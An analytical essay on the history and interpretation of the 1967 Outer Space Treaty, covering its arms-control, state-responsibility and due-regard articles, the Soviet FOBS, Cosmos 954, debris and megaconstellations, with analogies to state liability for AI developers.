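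### From disarmament plans to two resolutions

Eisenhower also wanted the UN to verify every launch. The United States had proposed international checks on space objects since early 1957, before Sputnik, but the Soviet Union was then testing its first intercontinental missile and did not accept. According to the U.S. Department of State's history of the treaty, Moscow also refused until 1963 to reserve space for peaceful uses unless the United States gave up the foreign bases where it kept shorter-range missiles. Washington would have had to remove weapons already deployed near Soviet territory in exchange for a promise not to put weapons in orbit, which no one had yet done.

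The American position on inspection changed in 1962. Canada had proposed a separate ban on nuclear weapons in space, and a committee of American officials advised against it because it did not provide for inspection. President Kennedy asked them to consider a ban that each side would police with its own equipment. The Joint Chiefs of Staff objected, according to Buono's history of American space diplomacy, *The Province of All Mankind* (2025). They thought orbital weapons might soon compete with missiles on land and in submarines, that a ban without inspection would set a bad precedent, and that the Soviet Union could use the ban as cover to develop such weapons in secret.

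Kennedy overruled them on 2 October 1962. American diplomats approached the Soviets two weeks later, in the first days of the Cuban missile crisis, and the Soviets repeated their earlier answer about foreign bases.

The crisis gave both governments a reason to hurry. In August 1963 they and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but permits them underground. Each side trusted its own instruments to detect prohibited tests, so the treaty needed no inspectors. Six weeks later the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, told the General Assembly that his government was ready to ban nuclear weapons from orbit, and this time he did not ask for the removal of the bases.

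The Assembly then adopted two resolutions. Resolution 1884, of 17 October 1963, called on all states to keep weapons of mass destruction out of orbit and off celestial bodies. Resolution 1962, of 13 December 1963, declared that space was free for all to use and that no state could claim territory there. Neither resolution was binding, but both superpowers had publicly accepted the treaty's main promises more than three years before they signed it.

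### Two drafts and a trade

The Soviet probe Luna 9 made the first soft landing on the Moon in February 1966, and an American probe followed within months. Officials in Washington began to worry that astronauts might arrive before there was any binding rule on territorial claims. President Johnson called for a treaty on 7 May, and on 16 June the two governments submitted rival drafts. Arthur Goldberg, the American ambassador to the UN, later recalled that the two sides agreed on 80 per cent of the content when talks opened in Geneva in July.

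The American draft covered only celestial bodies, whereas the Soviet draft covered all of space. The United States accepted the wider scope, which did not interfere with anything it planned to do. Agreeing on inspection was harder. The American text, printed in the United Nations' *Draft Treaty Governing the Exploration of the Moon and Other Celestial Bodies* (1966), would have made every station and vehicle on the Moon "open at all times" to other countries with missions there, much as bases are in Antarctica. The Soviet Union would accept visits only "on a basis of reciprocity". American negotiators feared that this would let a country refuse inspection if it inspected nobody itself.

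The talks also stalled over the ground stations that track satellites. The Soviet Union wanted any country that hosted an American station to offer Soviet engineers a site too. Brazil, Mexico, Japan and Australia, which had agreed to host American stations, objected. In September the American secretary of state, Dean Rusk, warned Gromyko that if Moscow insisted, their two countries might be the treaty's only signatories. In Buono's account, a trade ended the deadlock. The United States accepted reciprocity and advance notice for visits on the Moon, and the Soviet Union agreed that access to tracking stations would be settled country by country.

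In a smaller dispute, the Soviet Union wanted to keep all military equipment off celestial bodies, and the United States replied that the rockets carrying astronauts had come out of military research. *The Evolution of the Outer Space Treaty* (Dembling and Arons, 1967), a drafting history by two NASA lawyers, records that the Soviets eventually gave way, while the Americans let them add "installations" to the list of forbidden military structures.

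Countries without space programmes also had some influence. The Soviet draft mentioned benefits for poorer countries only in its preamble, which is not binding, and Brazil and others had the promise moved into Article I. India objected, with less success, that the ban on weapons did not cover conventional ones.

Negotiators announced an agreed text on 8 December 1966, seven months after Johnson's statement. Governments began signing it on 27 January 1967, and the US Senate approved it in April by 88 votes to none.

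### Articles I, II and IV

Article I requires states to explore and use space "for the benefit and in the interests of all countries", whatever their level of development, and calls this activity "the province of all mankind". It also lets every state explore and use space, without discrimination and in accordance with international law. States have free access to all areas of celestial bodies and freedom of scientific investigation. Some senators worried that the requirement to benefit all countries would oblige the United States to share its communications satellites. Goldberg told them that it stated a general goal and that any sharing would need a separate agreement.

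Under Article II, outer space, including the Moon, "is not subject to national appropriation by claim of sovereignty ...". The delegates in Geneva spent only a few minutes on this article. The Antarctic negotiators had to work around seven existing claims, but nobody had yet claimed any part of the Moon. The Soviet Union had made no claim even after one of its probes, carrying Soviet emblems, hit the Moon in 1959. The article leaves open whether a country can own minerals it digs out of the Moon. The French delegate counted mining the Moon among the "uses" that Article I would permit.

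Article IV contains the treaty's arms control provisions. Its first paragraph commits states "not to place in orbit around the Earth any objects carrying nuclear weapons" or other weapons of mass destruction, not to install such weapons on celestial bodies, and not to station them in space "in any other manner". The second paragraph reserves the Moon and other celestial bodies "exclusively for peaceful purposes". It forbids military bases, installations, fortifications, manoeuvres and tests of any type of weapon there. Military personnel may still take part in research and other peaceful work, and states may use any equipment needed for peaceful exploration.

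The second paragraph does not apply to orbit, so the rules differ a great deal between the two places.

| Activity | In orbit around the Earth | On the Moon and other celestial bodies |
|---|---|---|
| Stationing weapons of mass destruction | Banned | Banned |
| Stationing conventional weapons | Not banned | Ruled out by the peaceful-purposes rule |
| Testing weapons | Not banned, except for nuclear explosions (under the 1963 treaty) | Banned |
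| Military manoeuvres | Not banned | Banned |
| Inspection by other states | No right to inspect | Visits with advance notice, on a basis of reciprocity |

Dembling and Arons attribute the difference to the military satellites that both superpowers already had. A rule that kept orbit wholly peaceful would have reopened the argument over those satellites and delayed the treaty. The same gap leaves states free to build conventional weapons that destroy satellites. Nuclear missiles may also pass through space on the way to their targets, because a missile in flight is neither in orbit nor stationed anywhere. The treaty does not define "weapons of mass destruction", but the Arms Control Association's *The Outer Space Treaty at a Glance* notes that people commonly take the term to mean nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

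No country may board or open another's satellite to look for a bomb. Cyrus Vance, the deputy defence secretary, admitted to senators that the Soviet Union could secretly put a small number of nuclear weapons into orbit. He argued that so few would not be a significant threat.

### Why the rivals agreed

Young's veil of uncertainty fits the ban on claiming the Moon better than it fits anything in the Antarctic Treaty. In 1966 either country could still have landed first. Neither could be confident of winning, so each had good reason to make sure that the winner could not claim the Moon. But the evidence that this swayed the negotiators is indirect. The State Department said it worried that claims would carry existing conflicts into space and restrict access. Both governments had also accepted the principle in a UN resolution of December 1961, only seven months after Kennedy set the goal of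 a Moon landing. Nobody knew then whether lunar ground was worth owning, and in the economic models that kind of ignorance gives early talks no advantage.

The two governments knew much more about orbital bombs. A missile in a silo can reach the other side of the world about half an hour after the order. A bomb in low orbit circles the Earth roughly every ninety minutes while the Earth turns beneath it, so it comes within reach of any one target only a few times a day. An attacker who wanted to hit many targets at once would need a large fleet of them, each with a rocket to bring it down, and the other side could track them and perhaps destroy them first. In September 1962 Roswell Gilpatric, then deputy defence secretary, said publicly that putting nuclear weapons in orbit was "just not a rational military strategy" for the foreseeable future. Article IV is therefore better evidence for the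 second condition, that the activity has little value at present, than for the first.

But orbital bombs were just as unattractive in October 1962, when Moscow refused a ban, as they were a year later, when it proposed one. In between came the shock of the Cuban crisis and a change in the Soviet view of spy satellites. For years Soviet diplomats had argued that photographing a country from above violated its sovereignty, and the CIA expected them to demand a ban on spy satellites in return for one on bombs. By the summer of 1963 the Soviet Union had useful spy satellites of its own and had dropped the objection. Buono calls Soviet acceptance of these satellites "the biggest prize of all" for Washington. Article I then protected them in practice by making space free for all states to use. I think this shared interest in spy satellites explains the timing better than the race to the Moon does.

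Both sides could also monitor space from the ground. According to the State Department's history, American officials supported Resolution 1884 despite its lack of inspections because they judged their tracking systems good enough to detect launches and objects in orbit. Radar can show that a satellite exists and where it is going, but not what is inside. This was enough for a ban on weapons that would be dangerous only in large numbers, since a fleet of unexplained heavy satellites would be hard to miss.

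Johnson's government had another reason to finish quickly in 1966. According to Buono, Rusk wanted a prompt deal to show that Washington and Moscow could still work together during the Vietnam War.

### A bomb that stops short of a full orbit

On 25 January 1967, two days before the Outer Space Treaty was signed, the Soviet Union carried out its first fully successful test of a weapon that goes into orbit. The Americans called it the fractional orbital bombardment system, or FOBS. An ordinary intercontinental missile climbs to about 800 miles and falls back to Earth. A FOBS missile instead enters an orbit only about 100 miles up, and before it completes one orbit, a rocket slows it so that it drops onto its target.

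Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, described the weapon to reporters on 3 November 1967, less than a month after the treaty took effect. Its low path would hide it from some American radars, and it could also approach from the south, which the main early-warning radars did not cover. Nobody could tell where it would land until its braking rocket fired, about three minutes before impact. McNamara said these advantages came with a smaller warhead and much poorer accuracy (*News Conference of Secretary of Defense Robert S. McNamara*, 1967). He thought its most likely targets were bombers on the ground, which need warning to take off. The United States had considered such a weapon some years earlier and decided it was not worth having.

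The tests showed that the superpowers could watch each other. Time's *The Space Bomb* reported that Washington had tracked eleven launches since September 1966. But American analysts did not conclude until the autumn of 1967 that the Soviets were probably testing a weapon, and McNamara could not rule out that they were practising the return of spacecraft.

He nevertheless held that the tests did not violate Article IV, because the article covers objects carrying nuclear weapons and nobody had evidence that the test vehicles carried any. American officials also argued that the treaty's drafters had meant to stop states from keeping bombs in orbit in peacetime, and that a FOBS missile, like any other missile, would stay in its silo until a war began.

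Edward Welsh, who headed the staff of the White House space council, objected that a spacecraft is in orbit once it is high and fast enough to circle the Earth, even if somebody brings it down before it completes a circuit. The Space Review's *FOBS, MOBS, and the reality of the Article IV nuclear weapons prohibition* quotes the memos in which officials debated this. Spurgeon Keeny of the National Security Council staff granted Welsh's technical point but thought the treaty's purpose mattered more. Keeny also worried about McNamara's emphasis on the incomplete orbit, because the same Soviet missile could clearly circle the Earth several times. If it ever did so without a warhead, Washington would have implied that a lawful test violated the treaty.

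The lenient reading suited the United States as well. At the same press conference, McNamara announced the name of a new missile defence, Sentinel, whose nuclear-armed interceptors would explode about 350 miles up. They too would enter space only in wartime, so American officials could hardly have argued that Article IV covered every nuclear weapon that might pass through space.

The treaty did not stop the Soviet Union from deploying FOBS. It built 18 silos and activated the first unit on 25 August 1969, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The FOBS of War*. The Soviets brought every test vehicle down before it completed a full orbit, which Moscow presented as keeping to the letter of the treaty. But the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) notes that this flight path also let Soviet crews watch the vehicles come down over their own territory, so they gave up little by obeying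 the rule. Tests ended in 1971. A 1991 Russian military report attributed the slowdown to the lack of an effective American missile defence to evade, not to international law. When the two governments wanted to ban FOBS, they named fractional orbital missiles in the 1979 SALT II arms treaty, which the United States never ratified.

### Did they ban only what nobody wanted?

Critics made this objection as soon as the negotiators had agreed on a text. The Chicago Tribune saw "nothing to gain" from a military installation on the Moon. Walter McDougall, a historian of the space race writing in the 1980s, called the treaty "all show and no substance" as a way of keeping weapons out of space. The history of FOBS supports the critics, because the Soviet Union wanted this orbital weapon and got it. If they are right, the treaty is a weak precedent for restricting AI systems that governments and companies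 already want. Verity Harding, a former head of policy at DeepMind, has nevertheless held it up as an example to follow.

Some Americans did see potential in orbital weapons, though. The US Air Force commissioned several studies of them in the late 1950s, and the Joint Chiefs opposed the ban in 1962 because they thought the technology might improve. The strategist Thomas Schelling thought bombs in orbit might make war less likely by making it harder for Khrushchev to believe a surprise attack could succeed.

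Each government might also have built orbital bombs that it thought inferior, only because it feared the other was building them. Khrushchev encouraged this fear in 1961 by boasting that the rockets that had carried cosmonauts could carry "other loads" to any place on Earth. Gilpatric's speech was partly meant to calm it. He said nothing would do more to stimulate a Soviet programme than an American one. A ban on a weapon that neither side much wants can still be useful if it lets both stop preparing for it. But American officials had decided against orbital bombs before the treaty existed, so nobody can show that it prevented an arms race.

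The better defence of Article IV is that it has no expiry date, while the military value of a bomb in orbit can change. In 1967 the only obvious use for one was to drop it on the Earth. Armies and economies now depend on thousands of satellites, and a nuclear explosion in orbit could disable many of them, as the Starfish Prime test did on a small scale in 1962. FPRI (2026), an American foreign-policy institute, describes Russian work on nuclear-armed satellites as part of an effort to deny others the use of low orbit in a nuclear conflict. It also reports that Vladimir Putin has revived orbital bombardment, which the 1967 reading of the treaty would allow. But Article IV does forbid stationing a nuclear-armed satellite in orbit, so to keep one there in peacetime Russia would have to break the treaty or leave it openly after a year's notice.

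## Making states answer for private companies in space

Some satellites were already privately owned in 1967, and the Outer Space Treaty covers them too. Article VI, in the text published by the US Federal Aviation Administration, makes each state responsible for its "national activities in outer space", whether government agencies or "non-governmental entities" carry them out. The state must ensure that these activities comply with the treaty, and private ones need "authorization and continuing supervision by the appropriate State Party". A government therefore cannot dismiss a foreign complaint about a satellite by saying that a company owns it.

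### From a ban on companies to a licence

The Soviet Union at first wanted to keep companies out of space. Its draft declaration, printed in the United Nations' *Report of the Legal Sub-Committee on the Work of Its First Session*, reserved all space activities "solely and exclusively" to states. The report is dated 9 July 1962. The next day NASA launched Telstar, a communications satellite that the American telephone company AT&T had built and paid for. In August Congress authorised the Communications Satellite Corporation (Comsat), a federally regulated private company.

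The United States would not accept a ban on private activity, but it could accept a rule that some state must always answer for that activity. Von der Dunk (2011), in *The Origins of Authorisation*, sums up the compromise as "private activity but public responsibility". The General Assembly adopted the compromise in the 1963 declaration of principles, and the Soviet Union copied it into its draft treaty of 1966. The American draft had no such article, but according to Dembling and Arons, the American delegate readily accepted the Soviet one and asked only to replace "nongovernmental bodies corporate" with "nongovernmental entities".

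Dembling and Arons wrote that the article would prohibit "strictly private, unregulated activity" in space, even once private activity became commonplace. The United States gave up little by conceding this in 1966, because federal agencies already regulated Comsat and a company that wanted to reach orbit needed a government rocket.

### What Article VI adds to ordinary law

Under the ordinary law of state responsibility, a government answers for its officials and for people who act on its instructions or under its control. It does not usually answer for private acts, although it may have a duty, called due diligence, to take reasonable care to prevent them. For example, the International Court of Justice held that when militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, the seizure itself was not Iran's act. Iran was at fault for failing to protect the embassy, and the occupation became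 Iran's act only after its leaders endorsed it.

Under the usual reading of Article VI, which comes from the lawyer Bin Cheng, a state breaks international law whenever one of its companies does so in space, however carefully the state supervised the company. Cheng pointed out that the article's first sentence makes states responsible for national activities and also for assuring that those activities comply with the treaty, so responsibility must mean more than supervision. If the sentence covered only companies already under a state's direction, it would just repeat ordinary international law.

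Curtis Schmeichel, a Canadian diplomat, reads "national activities" as activities of the nation, so a private venture counts only if the ordinary tests connect it to the state. He notes that "national appropriation" in Article II refers to acts of states, whereas Article IX mentions a state's "nationals" separately. He also doubts that negotiators would have made such a drastic change with so little debate. Stotler (2025), in *Interpretation as Creation*, finds both readings defensible, but most scholars follow Cheng, and there is evidence that governments do too.

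The two readings often lead to the same result. Suppose a company tests a weapon on the Moon, which Article IV forbids. A state that licensed the test would be responsible on either reading, because it may not authorise what the treaty forbids it to do itself. A state that failed to notice the test could be accused of failing to supervise the company. Völkerrechtsblog's *129 Words and the Weight of Worlds* (2025) concludes from such cases that the choice between the readings makes little practical difference. But if the company had deceived a diligent regulator, Cheng would hold the state responsible and Schmeichel would not.

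### One satellite, from licence to disposal

If a British company builds a communications satellite and pays an American company to launch it from Florida, the American government licenses the launch and the British government licenses the British company to operate the satellite. Dempsey's *National Laws Governing Commercial Space Activities* lists protecting the public and shielding the treasury from liability among the reasons states pass space laws. A licence can require the company to buy insurance and to repay the government for any damages the government has to pay.

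The two governments then agree which of them will register the satellite. If Britain does, it keeps "jurisdiction and control" over the satellite in orbit under Article VIII. It must keep supervising the company while the satellite is in orbit, including during its disposal.

An American case shows what supervision can involve. In 2002 Dish, a satellite television company, launched EchoStar-7 into geostationary orbit, high above the equator. In 2012 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses satellites' use of radio, approved a plan to raise the satellite 300 kilometres at the end of its life, out of the way of working satellites. In February 2022 Dish discovered that the satellite had very little fuel left, and raised it only about 122 kilometres before abandoning it.

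In October 2023, the FCC announced that Dish had admitted liability, agreed to a compliance plan and paid a $150,000 penalty (FCC 2023). It was the agency's first enforcement action over space debris. The penalty was tiny for a company with revenues in the billions, and the satellite stayed where it was. The FCC had a strong case because Dish's licence set a precise figure for disposal. Article VI has no rule on disposal, so a state with vaguer licences could have taken no action. American officials later presented the case to the UN, along with a $100,000 settlement over another satellite, HSAT-1, according to slides published by UNOOSA.

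### Who pays when something falls

Suppose part of the British satellite falls on a farm in Brazil. Brazil would rely mainly on Article VII, which covers liability for damage even if nobody has broken a rule.

| | Responsibility (Article VI) | Liability (Article VII) |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | A national activity that breaks international law | Damage by a space object to another state or its people |
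| Which state answers | The state whose national activity it is | Every launching state |
| Does it require a breach? | Yes | No |
| What the state owes | To end the breach and repair the harm | Compensation |

The United Nations' *Convention on International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects* (1972) defines a launching state as one that launches an object, procures its launch, or provides the territory or facility for it. The United States qualifies because the rocket left from Florida. Britain probably qualifies because its company bought the launch, although von der Dunk notes that lawyers disagree about whether a private purchase counts.

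The Convention sets two standards of liability. For damage on the ground or to an aircraft in flight, a launching state is "absolutely liable", so the injured state need only prove that the object caused the damage. For damage to another state's satellite in space, a launching state pays only if it, or someone it is responsible for, was at fault. The distinction makes sense because satellite operators chose to take the risk, whereas a farmer did not and cannot dodge a falling satellite. But fault is hard to prove in orbit because no binding traffic code defines careful flying.

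Brazil could claim the full sum from either government, and whichever paid could seek a share from the other. Brazil would normally have a year to present its claim through diplomatic channels. If a further year of talks failed, either side could ask for a three-member commission. The commission's award would be binding only if both sides had agreed to that, and otherwise they would only have to consider it "in good faith". An American farmer hit by the same debris could not use the Convention against the United States, because it excludes a launching state's own nationals.

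### Cosmos 954

The best-known claim under these rules concerned a government satellite. On 24 January 1978 Cosmos 954, a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite, broke up over north-western Canada and scattered debris across the Northwest Territories, Alberta and Saskatchewan. The Soviet Union had given no warning. The Soviet ambassador told Canadian officials that the reactor should burn up completely and that any pollution would be insignificant. According to the Canadian statement of claim in JAXA's *Settlement of Claim between Canada and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1981), nearly all the fragments that search teams then found were radioactive, and some were lethally so.

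The search and clean-up lasted until October and cost nearly C$14 million. Canada claimed C$6,041,174.70, leaving out what it would have spent anyway on staff and equipment. It argued that radioactive debris had made land unfit for use, which amounted to "damage to property", though it did not allege that the debris had injured anyone or wrecked a building. It also argued that it had a duty to limit the harm by cleaning up, and that the satellite's arrival violated Canadian sovereignty.

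After three rounds of talks in 1980, the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million, about half the claim and a little over a fifth of the total cost. The settlement does not mention the Convention or, as *After the Fall* notes, expressly acknowledge legal liability. No commission ruled on Canada's arguments, so it is still uncertain how far a state can recover the cost of a clean-up. Still, a superpower paid a smaller neighbour just over three years after the accident, without going to court. It helped that the source of the debris was clear, since one fragment had Cyrillic lettering and Soviet officials admitted that the satellite was theirs.

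### Where the system is weak

The treaty does not define "national activities". Von der Dunk describes three theories of what the term covers: whatever a state's citizens and companies do, the launches for which the state is liable, or anything the state has legal power to control. National laws differ accordingly. New Zealand requires permits for some payloads launched overseas. Critics of the British law complained that even a bank financing a satellite might need a licence.

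The treaty also makes "the appropriate State", in the singular, responsible for supervision, without explaining how to choose between several candidates. The states that license private activities have all treated themselves as appropriate. This works when two governments both want to supervise a company, but not when neither does. Sales in orbit create another gap. If the British company sold its satellite to a Kenyan company, Kenya would be responsible for the buyer's activities but would not become a launching state. The United States would remain liable for any damage but would have no power over the new owner.

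A company may also look for a lenient government. In January 2018 the American start-up Swarm launched four tiny satellites on an Indian rocket without permission from the FCC, which had refused it for fear that the satellites would be too small to track. The FCC could penalise Swarm because it was an American company, and Swarm paid $900,000. A company founded elsewhere would have been harder to penalise. The legal scholar Muhammad Rabeet Ali warns that operators can choose the law that governs them by choosing where to register, which he calls "orbital regulatory arbitrage" (paper summarised in Legal Theory Blog, *Ali on Mega-Constellations and Orbital Data Centres*, 2026). He would require a genuine link between a satellite and the state that registers it. Liability should discourage states from attracting careless operators, but only if those states think a large claim is likely.

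The most serious weakness is that no outside body reviews the licences a state grants. Other states may request consultations under Article IX if they expect harmful interference, but they cannot veto a project, even one as large as the million satellites now proposed as orbital data centres. In *Private companies could ruin the night sky for the entire world*, Pultarova (2026) makes the same complaint about American approval of projects that would change the sky over every country.

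Under Article VI, a state can complain to another government about that country's companies in space, but nobody has the authority to decide which government is right. In December 2021 China notified the UN Secretary-General that satellites from Starlink, the network run by the American company SpaceX, had come dangerously close to its space station. The United States replied that there had been no significant risk of a collision.

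### Could states answer for AI developers?

An AI version of Article VI would make each government answer for the companies that develop advanced models under its jurisdiction. Chesterman (2025) points out in *Silicon Sovereigns* that companies released all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford researchers tracked for 2022, and that governments outside the European Union have hesitated to regulate AI for fear of losing a competitive advantage. The United States had hardly any space companies to answer for when it accepted Article VI, but an AI version would make it responsible for some of its most valuable firms.

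The closest equivalent to a launch licence would be permission to train a model with more than a set amount of compute, the specialised chips and data centres that AI requires. A second licence could cover release to the public. Continuing supervision might include safety tests, accident reports, and protection of the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that anyone would need to run a copy. A regulator could also order the company to withdraw a dangerous model. All this is feasible while the model runs only on computers that the developer controls. However, other governments might never learn of an unlicensed training run, because from outside it looks much like any other work in a data centre, whereas they can see a rocket take off.

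Supervision becomes much harder once copies of a model spread. Suppose a French company trains a model in Norway and publishes the weights. Somebody in Brazil removes its safeguards, and a criminal in Turkey uses the altered copy to shut down a hospital in Kenya. If AI law adopted the launching-state rule, France and Norway would have to compensate Kenya, although neither could recall the model or control the criminal. If the law instead held states responsible for people under their jurisdiction, Kenya would have to seek compensation from Brazil or Turkey, whose governments may never have heard of the model. Investigators might not be able to tell which model the criminal had used, since a cyberattack leaves no evidence as clear as Cyrillic lettering on a piece of metal.

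A treaty could make the developer's state strictly liable for accidents with models under the developer's control. If weights were stolen and better security would have prevented the theft, the state might be liable only if it had supervised the developer poorly. Published weights are the hardest case, because permanent liability for every copy would push governments to ban publication, even of models that do far more good than harm. The treaty would also need a new definition of "damage", because the 1972 Convention covers death, injury, and loss of or damage to property, and many harms from AI would be none of these.

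The best argument for copying Article VI is that states could agree on it without first agreeing how to run an AI industry. The United States and the Soviet Union settled on making governments answer for companies in space even though they could not agree on whether companies belonged there. The rule needs no new international agency, and it gives a government that may have to pay for an accident a reason to demand tests and insurance beforehand. There is some sign of this effect in space law. Stotler thinks fear of responsibility has slowed American approval of new activities such as space mining and repairing satellites in orbit. Strict responsibility would also stop a government from excusing itself because a developer had hidden a problem. Such concealment is a real danger when developers know far more about their models than regulators do.

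The best argument against relying on state liability is that compensation comes after the harm. C$3 million could help pay for a clean-up in northern Canada, but no payment could make up for an AI-designed epidemic that killed millions of people. Prevention would depend on the developer's own government, which may badly want its companies to stay ahead and would face no outside inspection. Liability could even give that government a reason to help hide an accident. Treating private acts as acts of the state also carries risks in wartime. In 2022 a Russian diplomat described the use of commercial satellites in combat as indirect participation in the conflict and said such satellites could become legitimate targets. Russia or another country might apply the same reasoning to a company that supplies AI to an army.

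A narrower rule would make states answer only for poor supervision, much as states that sponsor seabed mining companies do. Governments would find this easier to accept because they would not have to pay for every misuse of a copied model. But a country that suffered harm would have to prove that another government had been careless, and that government and its company would hold most of the evidence.

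## How the space treaty has aged: debris, weapons tests and megaconstellations

In 1967 the American and Soviet governments carried out nearly every space launch, and low orbit was so empty that a dead satellite seemed harmless. Private companies now own most satellites, and one of them, SpaceX, has a licence for up to a million more. The text of the Outer Space Treaty has not changed since then. Article IX, its main rule on how the users of space should treat one another, grew partly out of a dispute about putting copper needles in orbit.

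### Due regard and consultation

In May 1963 the US Air Force released about 480 million hair-thin needles at an altitude of roughly 3,600 kilometres to test whether a belt of them could relay radio signals. Astronomers in Britain and elsewhere had objected for years that the needles might spoil their observations, but no rule required the United States to consult them. That December the UN General Assembly put a duty to consult into its declaration of principles, and the treaty's drafters included it in Article IX.

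Under Article IX, states must act in space "with due regard to the corresponding interests" of the other parties. If a state has "reason to believe" that an activity planned by it or its citizens would cause "potentially harmful interference" with other countries' peaceful activities, it must hold international consultations before going ahead. A state that expects another's plans to harm it may request consultations.

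The treaty does not define "due regard" or "harmful interference". A state planning an activity judges for itself whether it has reason to expect such interference, and if it does consult other states, it need not change its plan. When the US Navy shot down a failing American satellite in February 2008, American officials told other governments beforehand but denied that Article IX required them to. China's 2021 complaint about Starlink relied on Article V, which concerns dangers to astronauts. No government is publicly known to have formally invoked Article IX's consultation procedure.

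Article IX is also poorly suited to gradual harm. A belt of needles was a single experiment that people could object to in advance, but few individual satellite launches interfere with anyone.

### Three weapons tests and an accident

Four events between 2007 and 2021 show how weak a restraint Article IX has been. Three were anti-satellite weapons tests, in which a government destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile. The fragment counts below cover only pieces big enough to track, roughly ten centimetres or more across.

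| Date | Event | Altitude | Tracked fragments | What became of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 January 2007 | China destroys Fengyun-1C, an old weather satellite | about 865 km | about 3,500 | Most are still in orbit |
| 10 February 2009 | Iridium 33 and Cosmos 2251 collide by accident | about 790 km | about 2,300 | Roughly half are still in orbit |
| 27 March 2019 | India destroys Microsat-R | about 280 km | about 130 | All had fallen by 2022 |
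| 15 November 2021 | Russia destroys Cosmos 1408, a dead spy satellite | about 480 km | about 1,800 | Nearly all have fallen |

Altitude matters because the thin upper atmosphere slows fragments until they fall, and there is far less air at 865 kilometres than at 280. India chose a low target for this reason, but the impact threw some pieces above the International Space Station. China consulted nobody and confirmed its test only twelve days later, after American officials had made it public. The European Space Agency's yearly debris survey, ESA (2026), still lists fragments of Fengyun-1C among the objects that passed close to working satellites in 2025.

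Russia's test endangered its own cosmonauts. Two were among the seven people on the space station who had to shelter in their capsules as the debris cloud passed.

In 2009, Cosmos 2251, a dead Russian military satellite, collided with Iridium 33, which belonged to an American telephone company and could still steer. Nobody had warned the company of a likely collision, because public predictions that day showed the satellites missing each other by more than 500 metres. Neither government made a claim against the other.

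None of the three tests broke an express ban, because Article IV leaves a gap for conventional weapons. Critics could argue only that China, India and Russia had failed to show due regard for other states' interests or to consult them. The United States was also poorly placed to accuse them, because it had destroyed satellites itself in 1985 and 2008.

### Why collisions rise faster than satellites

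If objects move at random through a layer of space, the expected rate of collisions is roughly

*R* ≈ ½*N*²*σv*/*V*

where *R* is the number of collisions per second, *N* is the number of objects, *σ* (sigma) is the target area that two objects present to each other, *v* is their average speed relative to one another, and *V* is the volume of the layer.

Each second, an object sweeps out a tube of volume *σv*, so the chance that any particular neighbour is inside it is *σv*/*V*. Each of the *N* objects has about *N* neighbours, which gives the factor of *N*². The factor of one half corrects for counting every pair twice. Doubling the number of objects therefore quadruples the number of collisions.

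Thiele, Heiland and colleagues (2025), in *An Orbital House of Cards*, applied this formula to the crowded layer around 550 kilometres, where many of SpaceX's Starlink satellites fly. Their figures imply about 3,600 satellites in a layer 30 kilometres thick, with a volume of 18 billion cubic kilometres. The average relative speed is about 10 kilometres per second. Because the satellites can be 30 metres long, they treated any pass within 10 metres as a possible collision, which makes *σ* about 300 square metres, or 0.0003 square kilometres. So

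*R* ≈ ½ × 3,600² × 0.0003 × 10 / 18,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000011 per second

or about one possible collision every 11 days. With twice as many satellites it would be one every three days, and with ten times as many, about nine a day.

No such collisions are happening, because operators keep the satellites in orderly formations and steer them out of danger. Thiele and colleagues report that Starlink satellites made 148,696 avoidance manoeuvres between June and November 2025, or one every 1.8 minutes. If steering prevented 999 out of every 1,000 collisions, to take an invented figure, the 11 days would become about 30 years. With ten times as many satellites, the 30 years would shrink to less than four months unless steering also became a hundred times more reliable.

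Steering cannot prevent a collision when neither object can manoeuvre, or when one is a fragment too small to track. *The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth* (2026) estimates that low orbit contains more than a million pieces between one and ten centimetres across, and even pieces this small can wreck a satellite.

Steering to avoid collisions can also fail everywhere at once. During the solar storm of May 2024, the upper atmosphere swelled, nearly half of all active satellites in low orbit had to manoeuvre within three days, and predictions of their positions became unreliable. Thiele and colleagues calculate that, if all manoeuvres stopped, the average time until a possible collision somewhere in low orbit was 164 days in January 2018, 5.5 days in June 2025 and 2.5 days in May 2026. These figures depend heavily on what counts as a possible collision. Counting only passes within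 about 5 metres, instead of 10, raises the 2025 figure to 23 days, but the trend is the same.

A collision makes fragments, which make further collisions more likely. The NASA scientist Donald Kessler warned in 1978 that this could become a chain reaction. It would take decades or centuries, and most new debris still comes from explosions and other break-ups rather than collisions. But ESA expects debris in low orbit to keep increasing even if nobody launches anything again. If current practices continue for 200 years, it predicts that the risk will be four times its first target for a sustainable environment, which it based on 2014 launch traffic.

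These forecasts could be too optimistic. *Averting `Gravity'* (2026) notes that the long-term simulations behind ESA's debris policy assume that satellites in large networks avoid every collision. It also cites a calculation that six of sixteen existing and planned networks exceed the runaway threshold, the point at which collisions create debris faster than the atmosphere removes it.

### A licence for a million satellites

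*Chain Reactions in Space* (2025) counts 852 active satellites in 2004 and 9,115 in 2023. The total is now about 16,000. O'Callaghan's *If millions of satellites launch to space, is chaos the inevitable outcome?* (2026) gives about 15,000, while Broadband Breakfast's *SpaceX Seeks FCC Approval For One Million Satellites in Space* (2026) reports an ESA count of 16,910, which probably includes dead satellites. Most of the growth comes from megaconstellations, which are networks of thousands of satellites run by one operator. Starlink alone passed 10,000 active satellites in March 2026.

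On 30 January 2026 SpaceX asked the American regulator, the FCC, for permission to launch up to a million more satellites. These would be solar-powered data centres in orbit, computing for AI. Earlier that month, the FCC (2026) had raised the number of second-generation Starlink satellites it authorised to 15,000 and put off a decision on the rest. It approved the request for up to a million satellites on 25 November.

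The network, called Starmind, may use six altitude bands between 500 and about 1,000 kilometres. The FCC accepted SpaceX's debris plan only for the two bands below 600 kilometres (GeekRadar, *SpaceX can put data centers in orbit*, 2026). Before using the four higher bands, SpaceX must submit a final plan for disposing of old satellites there. It must have one satellite working by November 2033, 100,000 by 2035 and the full million by 2040. It must also report twice a year on re-entries and close approaches.

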